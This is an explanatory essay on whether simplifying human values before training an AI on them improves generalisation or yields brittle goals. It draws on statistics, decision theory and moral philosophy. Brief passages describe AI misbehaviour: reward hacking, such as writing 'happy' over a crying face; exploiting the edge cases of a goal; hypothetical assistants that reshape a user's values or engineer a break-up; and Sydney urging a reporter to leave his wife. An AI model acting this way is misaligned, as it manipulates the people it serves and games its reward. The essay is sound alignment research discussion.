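# Simplifying human values before training an AI on them: better generalisation or brittle goals?

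## The proposal and the statistical idea behind it

Values regularisation is a proposal for training artificial intelligence on a simplified version of human values. People make many moral judgements, some of which contradict each other. Developers would distil these judgements into a smaller, more consistent set of values and train the AI system on that set instead. They would accept that the smaller set disagrees with some of what people think. The rationale comes from statistics, where a simple curve that misses a few data points often predicts new data better than a complicated curve that passes through all of them. "Values regularisation" is a convenient name, not an established term.

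Take a woman who holds that all lying is wrong. One day she hears of a man who lied to a killer about where his neighbour was hiding, and she praises him for it. Her principle and her verdict cannot both stand. Applied to her, the proposal has four steps:

1. Developers collect her judgements, by asking her about many different lies and recording each verdict.
2. They look for conflicts, such as the one between her general principle and her praise for the man.
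3. They distil a simpler set of values that keeps most of her verdicts, perhaps "do not lie, except to save a life".
4. They train the AI on the distilled rule, and leave out the verdicts that do not fit it.

People who work on the problem agree on much of this. *What are human values* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) splits the task of aligning AI with human values into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on the target. Values regularisation also requires the target to be simpler than the elicited values, even when they come from only one person and even if simplifying them loses some accuracy.

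### Fitting, overfitting and λ

Fitting a model to data means adjusting it until its outputs match the data. Suppose a gardener with a shaky hand measures a plant every day for ten days. A straight line drawn through the measurements will miss most of them by a little. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten exactly, but it has to bend to follow the measurement errors. For day twelve, the line still predicts a believable height, while the curve may well predict a negative one. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that the curve matches chance variations in the data so closely that its predictions on new cases get worse.

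Regularisation is the usual remedy. Instead of looking for the model with the least misfit, the statistician looks for the model that minimises

misfit + λ × complexity

Misfit measures how far the model departs from the data, and complexity measures how elaborate the model is. The statistician chooses the number λ (lambda), which sets how heavily complexity is penalised.

To see what the choice does, suppose the woman has judged 100 lies, condemning 94 and excusing six. Four of the six each saved a life. The fifth was a friend's lie, which she excused because she likes him. The sixth was a daughter's lie to comfort her dying mother. Let misfit be the number of verdicts a rule gets wrong, and complexity the number of clauses in the rule.

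| Rule | Misfit | Clauses | Total at λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate verdict for each of the 100 lies | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Do not lie, except to save a life | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 202 |
| Do not lie | 6 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 106 |
| No rule: every lie is permissible | 94 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |

When λ is zero, nothing has a lower total than the bare list of verdicts, which is perfectly accurate but gives no guidance on the 101st lie. At λ = 2, the rule with an exception for saving lives has the lowest total. Once λ passes 4, the exception adds more to the total than it removes by getting four more verdicts right, so a flat ban on lying has the lowest total. Above 88, the lowest total comes from having no rule, even though she condemned almost every lie she heard about, which is an example of underfitting, the opposite of overfitting.

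The two verdicts that drop out at λ = 2 illustrate much of the dispute over values regularisation. Losing her favouritism towards a friend looks like a gain, but losing her sympathy for the daughter may be a loss. The formula treats them the same, counting each as one error.

Statisticians normally choose λ by setting aside part of the data, fitting models to the rest at several values of λ, and keeping the value that best predicts the part set aside. Developers could similarly set aside twenty of the woman's verdicts and check which rule predicts them. But this would not test the rules on situations that nobody has yet imagined, which are the situations for which the developers wanted simpler values.

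### Cases unlike the training data

Such cases are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the cases developers used to train the system. The change from the old kind of case to the new is called a distribution shift. A rule that works well before the shift may fail after it, because features that always appeared together in the training data can appear separately in new cases.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, gave a toy example in an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI receives its reward based on images of people. Images of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, and the others have "sad". It makes no difference whether the reward tracks the smile or the word until the AI gains the ability to change the text. An AI whose reward tracks the word can then get reward by writing "happy" over a crying face.

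A capable AI would run into many such cases, for two reasons. It could create situations that have no precedent, for instance through new technology. It would also compare possible actions and take a strange one if it scored highest, whereas a program that reads medical scans sees a strange scan only when a patient has one. *Value generalisation theory of change*, an essay on how AI might extend human values, argues that an optimising AI will search the edge cases of its goals because high nominal scores are available there, and that in these same cases the score diverges from the intended result.

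The same essay points out that people have not defined their own values that far out. "Prevent human suffering" is clear enough in a hospital, but much less clear when applied to an imperfect copy of a human mind running on a computer, or to a mixture of a human and a language model. In some cases, people may not yet have a verdict for the AI to predict, and the AI's values will have to supply one.

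### What gets simpler

Values regularisation simplifies the target, meaning the values on which developers train the system. Engineers already have ways to simplify the network that does the learning, whatever its target. They penalise large connection strengths (weight decay), switch off random parts of the network during training (dropout), or end training before the fit becomes too close (early stopping). A network under heavy weight decay can still learn a tangled set of values from tangled data, and developers could train a network on one simple principle without weight decay. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* draws a similar distinction. It borrows the terms "overfitting" and "early stopping" to discuss the danger of shaping an AI's desires too much or too little, but denies that dropout, weight decay or ordinary early stopping would solve the problem.

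A simple training target also doesn't guarantee that the AI will end up with simple motives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the fear that training will give an AI a messy set of inhuman drives, which happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or on unfamiliar inputs. The essay acknowledges that this fear has force, but expresses less worry about it than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI. If the fear is right, developers could distil human values very well and still fail at the fourth step.

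An AI might also simplify its own values after training. The researcher Richard Ngo describes this as value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. In values regularisation, people simplify the values before training and can inspect the result before any system acts on it.

### Early suggestions

The earliest traces of the idea are in forum comments. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), on the forum LessWrong, discussed how an AI might come to share human concepts. A commenter called orthonormal replied that the hard part was "truly out-of-sample cases". Orthonormal argued that an AI with nanotechnology, or with ways of manipulating people that no human brain can grasp, would have a lot of freedom in how it applied the concept "good" to its new options. A search for the best action would then probably end on an edge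 case where the AI applied the concept wrongly. Orthonormal hoped for a clever way to regularise the choice of model to exclude such cases, but had not seen one.

Another participant in the same discussion asked what this would mean in practice, and suggested a model that is confident about some moral judgements but not about edge cases. This aim is more cautious than that of values regularisation, which distils human values so that the model can extend them to strange cases instead of withholding judgement.

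Three years later, Armstrong (2018) made one of the first detailed attempts to distil values, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. He tried to extract one consistent reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) from a single person's inconsistent values, which is most of what the proposal requires before training. He wanted the result to be adequate and cared little about elegance. It should not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value should strongly influence it unless her other values firmly oppose that. He thought elegant and complete solutions were, like most utopias, no good for real humans. He warned that the more weight one gives to philosophical consistency and simplicity, the higher the risk of losing key parts of human values.

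A separate difficulty is that simplicity may not be enough to infer a person's values from their behaviour. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an observer who knows what a person would do in every circumstance. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how well or badly they pursue it. Many splits yield the same behaviour. The person may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, bad habits included. They may also be perfectly anti-rational and want the reverse, or want nothing in particular and follow a fixed routine. Armstrong proves that the simplest split need not be the sensible one, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The absurd splits are either simpler than the sensible one or differ from it in complexity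 only by a fixed amount. Rohin Shah, introducing the post when it was republished in a series on value learning, noted that the proof does not clearly extend to other kinds of regularisation, but took it as a sign that they would be insufficient too.

One reader disagreed in the comments and sketched a remedy that closely resembles the formula above. Developers would score each split by how well it predicts what people do, and by whether the reward alone favours what people do over what they avoid. They would then subtract a penalty for a complicated planner and a heavy penalty for a complicated reward, because overfitting the reward was the main worry. Armstrong doubted that such constraints would be enough. He wanted to see them written out in full, and suspected that this would show how tricky they were.

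The proof is a weaker objection to values regularisation than it may seem. The proposal starts from the verdicts people give when asked, and it assumes that those verdicts express their values, so it doesn't need simplicity to establish a link that simplicity cannot establish. The assumption can still be wrong, because people sometimes misreport what they care about.

In 2019 Armstrong published a longer research agenda. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. The AI would do most of the inference, and people would supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis. The method starts from "partial preferences", simple comparisons of the form "A is better than B" in the context where a person makes them. *Some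 Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises the method as sorting these by level, with preferences about preferences higher up, and aggregating them from the top down into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of whole histories of the world. Armstrong warned of overfitting, since a function could agree with every partial preference and be useless for anything else, and he wanted to generalise the preferences in a regularised way. He also repeated that elegance was a poor reason to sacrifice a genuine preference.

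The agenda comes closest to an early statement of the proposal, but regularisation is only one operation within it, and the agenda aims to keep as much of a person's values as possible. No early text seems both to set out all four steps and to recommend giving up some accuracy about human values to get better behaviour in new situations. The parts exist separately. The economist Robin Hanson made the curve-fitting argument about moral intuitions, and the pseudonymous writer niplav has compared methods for making inconsistent preferences consistent.

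A more recent essay, *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, makes a related argument. It roughly estimates, with a warning about the exact numbers, that an AI would need at least 20 billion demonstrations to learn values that vary along a thousand dimensions, and about 200 times fewer if the values vary along only a few. The essay argues that human values already vary along only a few dimensions, and that their inconsistency is what one should expect from lossy compression in the brain. If so, developers could look for an existing simple structure instead of imposing one.

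### Two predictions

Supporters of values regularisation expect it to improve generalisation. They think human judgements contain a good deal of noise and bias, and that an AI that learns all of it will carry it into situations where it does more harm. Opponents expect a brittle goal, one that gives acceptable results in familiar conditions but very bad ones when conditions change or when the AI pursues the goal harder. They think much of what looks like noise is value that the simple rule leaves out, as with the daughter at the bedside.

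A fair test would compare two systems that differ only in their target, one trained on raw judgements and the other on distilled values. Testers would give both systems cases increasingly unlike the training data and compare their choices with the verdicts that well-informed people reach after time to think. If distilled values improve generalisation, the system trained on them would agree with those verdicts more often, and its lead would hold or grow as the cases became less familiar. If they make its goals brittle, it would do well near the training data but fall behind the other system further away, especially in how bad its worst choices are, and the gap would widen as it gained more power to act on its goal.

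An AI trained on simplified values has to be compared with one trained on raw judgements, because the second will make mistakes in strange situations too. The testers would also have to report average and worst-case results separately. The AI trained on simplified values could agree with people more often than its rival and still make an unforgivable choice, in which case the predictions of better generalisation and brittle goals would both have come true.

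## How human values are inconsistent, and whether they should be made consistent

The second step of the proposal is to find the conflicts among a person's judgements. Some come from mistakes, while others arise because she really cares about two things that can conflict. Both kinds can look the same in a list of her judgements, so developers would need to know how a conflict arose to tell whether removing it would correct an error or change her values.

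### Random error and wording

Suppose the woman who judged the 100 lies hears on Monday about a nurse who told a dying patient that he was looking better. She condemns the nurse. On Friday she hears the same story and excuses the nurse. If she was just tired on Monday, the difference is random error, and developers could correct it by asking her several times and keeping her most common answer. But if her father fell ill on Wednesday, she may have learnt something about dying, and her most common answer may be worse than the one she gave on Friday.

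Machine learning researchers often treat every departure from a person's best choice as random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

Expected utility measures how good an option's likely results are by the person's own standards, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by one unit, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also err systematically. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and their estimates drift towards the first number they heard. Collecting more verdicts averages out random error, but systematic error persists and becomes easier to mistake for a firm conviction.

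One systematic error is the framing effect, in which people judge the same option differently depending on how someone describes it. A patient might accept an operation on hearing that 90 in 100 patients survive it, and refuse it on hearing that 10 in 100 die. The two descriptions state the same fact, so at least one of her answers is a mistake.

A woman might approve of one doctor for not starting a ventilator but condemn another for switching one off, even though both patients would have died within the hour. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will call the difference a framing effect, while someone who distinguishes killing from letting die will say she judged two different acts and may have got both right. Developers can't classify her verdicts as an error without taking a side in that argument.

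### A circle of three

Inconsistency can also run through several judgements, each of which looks sensible. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) imagines a candidate choosing between three university contracts in 1955:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. His preferences are circular, so whichever contract he takes, he likes another one better.

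Reversing any one of the three judgements repairs the circle:

| Judgement reversed | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each repair ranks a different contract first. Each contradicts one of the candidate's judgements and produces an equally simple ranking, so a formula that adds misfit to complexity gives all three the same total at every value of λ. The other three rankings contradict two judgements. Requiring consistency rules out the circle but doesn't determine which job he should take. Developers would need a further procedure, such as asking which judgement he holds least firmly.

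Whether the repair corrects an error depends on how he responds when someone shows him that his preferences are circular. He may realise that he was ignoring $500 differences that add up to $1,000, and withdraw one of the $500 comparisons. Or he may stand by all three comparisons, in which case any repair would override his judgement.

Some preferences only appear to be circular. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering, but prefers going mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home would make him a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. "Staying at home" therefore describes two different outcomes, and his preferences are consistent once we distinguish them. A developer who changed his preferences to remove the apparent circularity would discard his concern about cowardice.

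Anyone could explain away any set of circular preferences this way by dividing outcomes finely enough. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. But that requires a view about what it is rational to care about, much as the ventilator case requires a view about killing.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against circular preferences is that they leave a person open to exploitation. In Gustafsson's story, the candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers to let him swap A for C if he pays $20, then C for B for another $20, and then B for A for a third $20. He accepts each offer because he prefers the new contract to the one he has. He ends up with contract A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

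A candidate who knew all the offers in advance would avoid losing money. He would see that accepting the second swap leads to the third, so he would take C and stop. Gustafsson therefore gives a version in which the dean asks for the money first. The candidate can pay $20 to keep A and end the offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. Working backwards, the candidate sees that he would accept the last offer, since he prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So the opening offer is a choice between B and A minus $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

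The argument has six premises:

1. Someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount for it.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
3. A rational person predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least while she has made no irrational choice.
4. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead, and not on those already passed up.
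5. The series of offers could happen.
6. If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

On this argument, circular preferences are irrational even for someone who never meets such a dean. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have questioned both whether the person can really be exploited and whether that would make him irrational. He adds that the classic argument covers only circular preferences. It doesn't apply to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, although these preferences are also inconsistent.

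The sixth premise limits what developers can take from the argument. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. Supporters of values regularisation need a claim about effects, because they want an AI to act better in unfamiliar situations.

Economists have a way to estimate how much a person's circular preferences could cost her. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who spends 11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8. Later, at different prices, she spends 9 on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. Each purchase reveals a preference for the basket she bought, so the two purchases contradict each other, and a trader could extract 3 + 2 = 5 from her. The index averages these amounts over all the circles in her purchases. Developers might be able to use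 a similar figure to identify which contradictions are serious, but not to determine which choice was the mistake.

It is also unclear why the loss should persuade the candidate to change his preferences. He prefers A to A minus $60, but he also preferred each of the three swaps that took him from one to the other. If he revises his preferences because of the loss and ignores the improvements, he is giving one preference more authority than the rest, and the circularity gives him no reason to do that. He could equally decide that he doesn't mind losing $60, which would make him less coherent.

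In practice, people don't reason like this. Someone with circular preferences about jobs doesn't conclude that all jobs are equally good, and he will probably be annoyed at losing the money. His annoyance suggests that he also prefers not to go round in circles, which gives him a reason to become more coherent. Someone without that preference would need other reasons to accept premises 2 and 6.

### Options left unranked

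Some AI safety researchers have made a stronger claim than Gustafsson's about circles, citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove an agent will sometimes adopt a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. If such theorems existed, they would be a strong reason to replace tangled human values with a single utility function.

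The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), went through the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves this. The most famous is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It says that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
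- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

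Much therefore depends on completeness, which the theory assumes but human preferences seem to lack. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, as it would with one of two identical piles of banknotes. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

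A gap isn't an inconsistency, since none of her judgements clash. It does permit a money pump, in which a series of trades leaves her poorer. She owns the egg and trades it for the album, because she doesn't prefer the egg. She then trades the album for the egg minus a dollar, because she doesn't prefer the album either, and ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that nothing in her preferences forces her to make both trades, and that she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar. As long as she knows which trades are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, she can follow this policy without ever acting against those preferences.

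Gustafsson would object that the policy breaks premise 4, because it makes her choice depend on an option that is no longer available. He holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, and by premise 4 it can't be the last one. He concludes that the first trade was irrational, and uses this to build a money pump that does force people with gaps to lose. Thornley replies that whatever rationality requires of people, an advanced AI could remember what it had turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, and think the policy's success counts against premise 4 as a requirement on anyone.

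Thornley's argument seems stronger, since it is hard to see what is wrong with remembering a dollar. But his defence covers only gaps in preferences. It assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to the candidate whose preferences among contracts run in a circle.

Some commenters on Thornley's post thought he had defined coherence theorems too narrowly. One found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without it. Thornley replied that he was denying even the weak claim that every agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility would adopt a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

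Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise two further objections to expected utility as a standard. First, for many utility functions, no known method can compute the consistent choice in a practical amount of time, so an agent with limited resources may do better to approximate. Second, the standard barely constrains what an agent wants, since even an agent that never does anything can count as maximising some utility function. Distilled values could likewise be perfectly coherent but worthless.

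Developers may also create inconsistencies through the way they collect judgements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply preference data for training AI usually have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable. Suppose the woman with the egg has to choose, and one day she picks the egg over the album, while on another she picks the album over the egg plus a dollar. She also prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Her recorded preferences form a circle, but only because she had to choose between things she couldn't compare. Making them consistent would give her a ranking that she has never held.

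Some people's preferences may be both incomplete and intransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, found departures from completeness and transitivity together in its data. Existing theories mostly drop only one of these conditions. A theory could in principle drop both, but according to the study, nobody has yet put one into the standard form or tested it.

Filling a gap in a person's preferences corrects an error only if they haven't thought the question through or lack a fact that would settle it. Otherwise it adds to their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. An AI with a complete ranking would steer everyone facing this choice toward the same option before they had made up their minds.

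### Plural goods

Many philosophers think that gaps like hers are a correct response to the options. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, held that there are many genuine goods, that some conflict, and that no common scale measures them all. More liberty can mean less equality, and a society that gives up some of one for the other loses something real even if it chooses well.

Bernard Williams compared moral conflict with conflict between beliefs. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other concludes that at least one is false, and loses nothing by dropping it. But someone who breaks a promise to a friend to save a stranger's life still owes the friend something, if only an explanation, because the obligation to keep the promise was real even though saving the life mattered more.

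The analogy with statistics depends on there being a true value to estimate. The gardener's measurements scatter around a true height, so a smooth curve can get closer to the truth by ignoring the scatter. If Berlin and Williams are right, conflicting judgements may not be imperfect measurements of any single value, and smoothing them would remove part of what the developers set out to capture.

Ruth Chang makes this idea more exact. She argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other. They don't seem equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't clearly beat Michelangelo. Chang argues that they can still be compared. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a terrible composer, and we can imagine that composer improving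 in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart. She argues that no tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and the relation between them must be parity.

Her opponents reply that removing one grain also never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap, yet removing enough grains does. They say that "more creative" is merely vague, or that one of the two men was more creative and people can't tell which. If people can't tell, a complete ranking might improve on what anyone now believes, but if the two men are on a par, any ranking misdescribes them.

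Genuine moral dilemmas are the hardest cases. Imagine a mother who can hide only one of her two children from soldiers. She believes that she must protect each of them. Nothing is wrong with these beliefs, and they conflict only because of the soldiers. In ordinary life she can act on both. A developer could make her values consistent by adding "protect the elder first", but that would change them, and most people would think for the worse. An AI facing such a case would still need a way to decide, but it could draw lots without concluding that either child had a weaker claim.

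Pluralism doesn't justify every inconsistency. It doesn't justify the patient's refusal of an operation because of how the surgeon described it, since only one good was at stake and she misjudged it. Pluralism also lets people describe a bias as one more good. The woman who excused her friend's lie might say that loyalty and honesty are both valuable, and developers would have to decide whether loyalty was really her reason.

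### One person, several parts

Goods can also conflict within one person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who works to support their family until the work starts to damage their family life. Removing either motive would make this person more consistent, but both motives are sound and only the balance between them is off. The paper proposes adding up the conflict between a person's layers of preference over time and keeping the total below some tolerable level, which need not be zero.

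In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argue that most plans for aligning AI with people don't account for such conflicts. They model a person as a set of parts with different goals, a picture of the world that the parts share, and an aggregation rule, something like a vote, that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could mean the result of the vote, the wishes of the individual parts, or the result of a better voting system. Kulveit and Hadshar find that existing plans mostly take one of three approaches implicitly, and that all three can fail.

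An AI can align with the result of a person's internal vote by doing what the person asks. But these votes, like elections, represent the voters imperfectly, and some parts of the person will lose out every time. A clever AI could also change the voters, by changing what the person values. For example, someone might ask an assistant to make him more productive at work. The assistant works out that friends, family, sport and art are competing for his attention, and that he would work more if he stopped caring about them. It fulfils his request by making him stop caring, and he loses most of his other values.

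Alternatively, the AI can align with the parts of a person, learning what each part wants and bargaining between them better than the person could. In one example, a woman asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and that on reflection she would leave. It books somewhere horrible to provoke the quarrel that will end the relationship. Some parts of her may want this, but the AI has overruled her own way of settling such questions.

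The AI could also learn the parts, the shared picture of the world and the rule all at once. Large language models do something like this by default. But the AI is supposed to think further ahead than the person can, and nobody knows how the parts would change as their thinking power grew. Some values are easier to work out than others and might come to dominate. Kulveit and Hadshar think the outcome might depend more on this process than on what the person originally wanted.

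Microsoft's chatbot Sydney illustrates the ambiguity in human values. It declared its love to a reporter and urged him to leave his wife, which plainly went against his wish to stay married. But he also wanted a shocking story, which Sydney's behaviour gave him.

An obvious remedy is to consult the person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about her own preferences. Sometimes this works well, as with a man who envies his brother and would be glad to stop. But a man who loves another man may wish he didn't because of what his church taught him, and many people in his position later decide that the wish was the mistake. In both cases, removing the conflict changes the man's values. Whether it improves them depends on which preference should prevail, and a meta-preference shouldn't prevail just because it is higher-level. Kulveit and Hadshar make the related point that consulting meta-preferences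 moves the conflict up a level, where there may be many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences to choose between.

They consider several other remedies:

- People could deliberate for thousands of years in a protected setting, but an AI that could be trusted to run it would already have to be well aligned.
- Bargaining between parts may favour those with the best predictions. The researcher Andrew Critch proved that a policy which wastes nobody's interests will, over time, give priority to whoever best predicts what the machine observes. A part whose values are easy to work out has more effort to spare for prediction, so it would tend to win.
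- Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, usually assumes that the voters share a picture of the world and that their preferences stay fixed.
- A market, in which the parts pay for influence with computing effort, would either give simple values a larger share or push complicated values to become simpler.
- Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, aims at the right problem, but nobody has turned it into something an engineer could build.

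Bargaining and markets are both directly relevant to values regularisation. Under either, a person's values could become simpler because simple values are easy to compute, not because anyone judged them better.

### Whether there is anything to simplify

A more radical view is that people have no stable set of values. On this view, "human values" is a useful way of describing what people do, like "national character", but what lies beneath their behaviour is moods, habits and circumstances. Part of the evidence is a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson watched seminary students who, on their way to give a talk, passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare helped him, compared with only 10% of those in a hurry, though the two groups presumably valued kindness about equally.

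The experiment is better evidence about behaviour than about values. A student who hurried past might agree afterwards that he should have stopped, and values regularisation starts from judgements like that one. A more troubling problem is that people may not form these judgements until someone asks for them. A guest who is asked whether he would prefer tea or coffee may invent a preference on the spot, perhaps by picturing a large coffee and a small tea.

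Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct many of their preferences, but they don't conclude that people have no values. They suggest that a person evaluates her options by several concepts, such as helpfulness or beauty, then weighs the results against each other as far as she can before deciding. The concepts could be fairly stable even if the weighing changes from day to day. If so, developers should ask people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, because two people who both excuse the nurse may have different reasons, which could lead them to disagree about the next case. Developers would also have to be careful how they ask, because the interviewer may influence the answer of a person who makes up her mind during the interview.

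## What makes one set of values simpler than another

In the table of rules about lying, complexity was the number of clauses in a rule. Other measures can give a different answer about which of two sets of values is simpler, for example "maximise pleasure" or "be a decent person".

The two sets of values each have one principle, so they are equally simple by that count. The count is easy to manipulate, since anyone can join ten principles with "and" and call the result one.

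Another measure of simplicity is the number of independent dimensions, meaning ways one outcome can be better than another while everything else stays the same. Someone who cares only about pleasure can score every outcome with a single number. Decency is far more complex by this measure because it includes honesty, kindness, fairness and much else. A person can be honest without being kind, so each of these needs its own number, and a weight to set it against the others.

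Description length is the length of the shortest statement of the values that a reader who knew nothing about people could still apply. Pleasure is probably simpler than decency by this measure too. A definition of pleasure would have to specify which states of which minds count and how to add them up, but a definition of decency would have to cover when a white lie is kind, how long one may keep a borrowed ladder, and thousands of other things.

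The order reverses if we measure simplicity by how easily the learner can express the values in concepts it already has. If a teacher tells a sensible twelve-year-old to be decent to a new boy, she will offer him a seat at lunch. If the teacher tells her to maximise pleasure, she has to work out whether teasing him would amuse the rest of the class more than it hurt him. A language model trained on human writing may be in a similar position. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that admits to speculating well ahead of the science, argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn mostly through language. If so, a language model has already learned much of what "decent" means, and developers can refer to that concept in a few words.

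### Description length depends on the language

Suppose a laboratory's dictionary defines "pleasure" for every kind of nervous system but has no entry for "decent", which takes 500 words to spell out. The instruction "maximise pleasure" is then two words long, and "be a decent person" is about 500. Now suppose a village dictionary has an entry for "decent", but the laboratory's sense of "pleasure" takes 50 words to spell out. There, "be a decent person" is four words long and "maximise pleasure" is about 50.

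The same thing happens with programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 500 words hardly matters when comparing two encyclopaedias, but it can decide which of two sets of values is simpler when each takes only a few words to state. The fixed amount has no upper limit, because someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of a person's values and every rival account is enormously long. Which languages count as reasonable is an open question.

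A reward can be short in English but very long in the terms a machine works with. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A driver may be trying to maximise "personal happiness", but nobody knows how to write that as a function of the states a learning program represents.

Ease of expression is therefore description length again, measured in the learner's own concepts. "Be a decent person" is short for a language model because the model already stores a great deal about decency. The phrase removes none of that complexity, so when developers rely on this kind of simplicity, most of what people would want to inspect before training is inside the model.

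### Why the simplest explanation of behaviour can be absurd

Armstrong proved that the simplest account of someone's behaviour need not be the sensible one, which is an objection to developers using description length to infer values from what people do. His paper with Sören Mindermann gives the full argument.

Take a man who eats a second slice of cake every evening and regrets it afterwards. His policy, π, is a complete record of what he would do in every situation. A pair of planner, p, and reward, R, explains him if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward into his policy. The argument then runs as follows:

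1. Any reward can explain him. Pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π, and the pair predicts him perfectly. Even complete knowledge of his policy rules out no reward at all.
2. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Anyone who has a pair can recover π with one more instruction, "apply p to R", so a very short pair would also be a very short description of π.
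3. Some absurd explanations come close to that minimum, because they need only π and a few lines of code.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else |
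| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything |
| Sensible | Pursues his aims, but with a weak will in the evening | Health, with some liking for cake |
| Sensible, reversed | The same planner, with its input negated | Illness, with some dislike of cake |

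The first three rows are among the simplest possible explanations, and the last two are about equally complex, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a man's values from their exact opposite. In the formula misfit + λ × complexity, every row has a misfit of zero, so the ranking depends only on complexity for any positive λ. An AI that acted on the wrong reward could do great harm. If it can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

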